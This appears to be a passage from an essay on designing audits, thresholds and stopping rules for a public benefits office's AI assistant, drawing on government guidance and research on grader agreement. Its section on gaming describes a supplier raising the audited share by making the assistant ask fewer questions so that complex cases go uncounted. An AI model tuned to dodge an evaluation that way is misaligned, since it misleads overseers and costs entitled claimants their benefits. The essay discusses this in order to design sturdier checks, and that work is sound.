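In 13 weeks, the audit would cover about 1,300 entitled people, which gives a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The assistant passes if the measured share is at least 57.7% and clearly fails if it is below 52.3%. Between those figures, the result is uncertain, so the office has to decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. If it favours claimants, staff handle complicated cases until there is more evidence. An assistant that truly matched the staff would pass about 19 times in 20. An assistant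 with a true share of 55%, as in the earlier table, would pass about one time in 40.

The stopping rule works faster because it doesn't depend on people filing claims. The assistant in the earlier table leaves 30% of entitled people unaware that they may have a claim, so the first week's audit would have a 99% chance of triggering the rule. At the staff's rate of 10%, chance alone would trigger it in about one week in 500.

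The date allows a month for the last people in the sample to file their claims. Months one to three are the exploratory period, but the stopping rule applies from the first week.

A baseline from last year could mislead if rents or the benefit rules have changed since. The UK government's guidance notes that digital delivery makes it easier to control who has access to AI, and recommends considering a randomised trial first. The office could send a random tenth of its visitors to staff during months four to six and compare them with the rest.

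### What official guidance and law require

Governments have begun to ask for parts of such a set. In Statement 12, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires agencies to choose metrics that suit the system and to document the trade-offs between them. The DTA warns that a single metric can give false confidence and that irrelevant ones can produce false alarms. It also says agencies should reconsider their metrics over time and check that the metrics record failures correctly. Although the statement is about success criteria, the DTA does not ask agencies to say what value would count as success.

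The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) gives British audit committees questions to ask. Two are especially relevant to pilots: how the organisation will score and measure its success criteria, and how it will use evidence to decide whether to stop, scale or redesign. The guide doesn't require numerical answers.

The National Audit Office also thinks that ordinary value-for-money tests are "often too narrow to judge innovation properly". Experiments take longer, fail more often and may bring larger rewards than established technology, so it calls judging both in the same way "a major flaw". But it distinguishes open-ended experiments from projects that start with a known problem, as the benefits assistant does. Its criticism of ordinary tests is a reason to give an experiment different criteria, such as what the team must learn by a certain date,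 but those criteria should still cover when to stop. The guide also warns of pilots that drift into live use without proper controls.

US Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 sets requirements for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Before deployment, an agency must document the intended purpose and expected benefit, support them with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and compare the system with existing processes. A reviewer who wasn't involved in development must examine the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system.

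These rules supply a purpose, a comparison and a decision-maker, but they don't set a minimum result. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the required practices. It may therefore have to end a deployment because an assessment is missing, but it doesn't have to end one because a completed assessment shows only a small benefit. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements and approve pilots of limited scale and duration, which are then exempt.

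The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. After selling the system, the provider must carry out *post-market monitoring* by collecting data on the system's performance to check that it still complies with the Act.

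The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing people's eligibility for benefits, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| | Purpose | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency, Statement 12 | Not in this statement | Required | Not required |
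| National Audit Office | Suggested question | Suggested question | No number; asks how the organisation will decide to stop |
| Office of Management and Budget, high-impact AI | Required | Metrics or qualitative analysis | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI | Required, set by the provider | Required | Required for testing, set by the provider |

Even the European thresholds might not help the benefits office. The provider sets them for the system's performance in tests, and can't know how many lost claims this office would accept for a shorter queue. The assistant might also fall outside both the American and the European rules, because it doesn't decide claims. The person who reads its reply makes the decision not to apply. The American list of presumed high-impact uses includes the ability to apply for benefits, but an agency could argue that a chatbot's general information is not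 a principal basis for any official decision.

### Gaming and paperwork

Goodhart's law applies to written targets too, but the office's criteria make some kinds of gaming harder. The supplier doesn't choose the conversations for the audit, and it can't easily fake a claim in the office's case files. It could still improve the share by configuring the assistant to ask fewer questions about people's circumstances, because many people with complicated cases would then not be counted.

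The office could avoid this problem by assigning visitors at random to the assistant or to staff and counting valid claims among all visitors in each group. If one visitor in five is entitled, a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of entitled visitors who claim would reduce valid claims from 12% of all visitors to 11%. The office would need about 21,000 visitors in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, but nobody would have to read their conversations.

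The criteria would still miss a harm that isn't on the list, such as the assistant recommending a moneylender. The audit might catch it if the caseworkers could note anything that troubled them as well as marking the set questions.

Another objection is that people may fill in the forms instead of thinking. What Works Scotland warns that an evaluability assessment can become "a form of window dressing" unless those involved have committed to acting on it. The office reduces this risk by naming a person and a date in its criteria and publishing both, so a tenants' group can ask what happened if no verdict appears. The criteria should also let the deputy head suspend the assistant over a caseworker's concern, even when every figure looks good. OpenAI's expert testers had no such authority when GPT-4o's replies felt slightly off to them. No document can make the deputy head use that authority,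 and Robodebt officials carried on despite having a tribunal's decisions in front of them.

### When graders disagree

An audit is also only as good as the people or models that grade it. Suppose two caseworkers each approve 90% of replies, but choose them at random. They will agree on 82% of replies (0.9² + 0.1²) by luck alone. Statisticians therefore use a chance-corrected score:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

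If the caseworkers agree on 88% of replies, the score is only 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. They would have to agree on about 96% to reach 0.80, the minimum Caban proposes for scoring that decides whether a system is deployed.

Evaluators of AI agents often don't report a chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban surveyed 55 papers that evaluate agents, or study how to, and 26 reported no such measure. In about 80% of the papers, the measure was unsuitable, incomplete or missing. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so these figures don't describe the whole field. Three other raters, all language models, checked the classifications.

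The survey also shows that the wording of a question affects how well raters agree. The four raters agreed well (0.834) on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected measure. They agreed less on whether the measure suited the study, and their estimates of the share of papers that failed this test ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The benefits office should likewise ask caseworkers whether a reply tells the person that they may have a claim, rather than whether the reply is good, because caseworkers are more likely to agree on the answer.

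The primary outcome needs even less judgement. Caseworkers only have to decide who is entitled, because the case files show who claimed. Before launch, two caseworkers could grade the same 100 old enquiries separately, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions until they agree often enough.

High agreement doesn't prove that graders are measuring the right thing. As Caban writes, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." For example, caseworkers who marked replies only for truth would agree almost perfectly.

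### Organisations without evaluators

Reading 500 conversations a week at six minutes each takes 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job. A large benefits office can afford that, but many organisations can't. The National Audit Office reports persistent shortages of specialist skills in government, and Holmes and colleagues say many organisations would find it hard to develop the skills for context specification. What Works Scotland describes an evaluability assessment as cheap compared with a full evaluation, but not free.

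A housing charity whose assistant has 50 conversations a week, ten of them with entitled people, would have data on 130 such people after 13 weeks. The margin of error would be about eight points, too wide to distinguish 60% from 55%, so a precise threshold would be of little use to the charity.

But the charity could read every conversation in five hours a week and phone the ten people a month later to ask whether they had claimed. If several said that the assistant had discouraged them from claiming, the charity would know enough to change the instructions. It would still need a named outcome, somebody to make the calls and somebody with the authority to switch the assistant off. Ten charities that used the same assistant and agreed on the same criteria would together have data on 1,300 entitled people, as many as the benefits office, though the combined figure could hide one charity where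 the assistant was doing badly.
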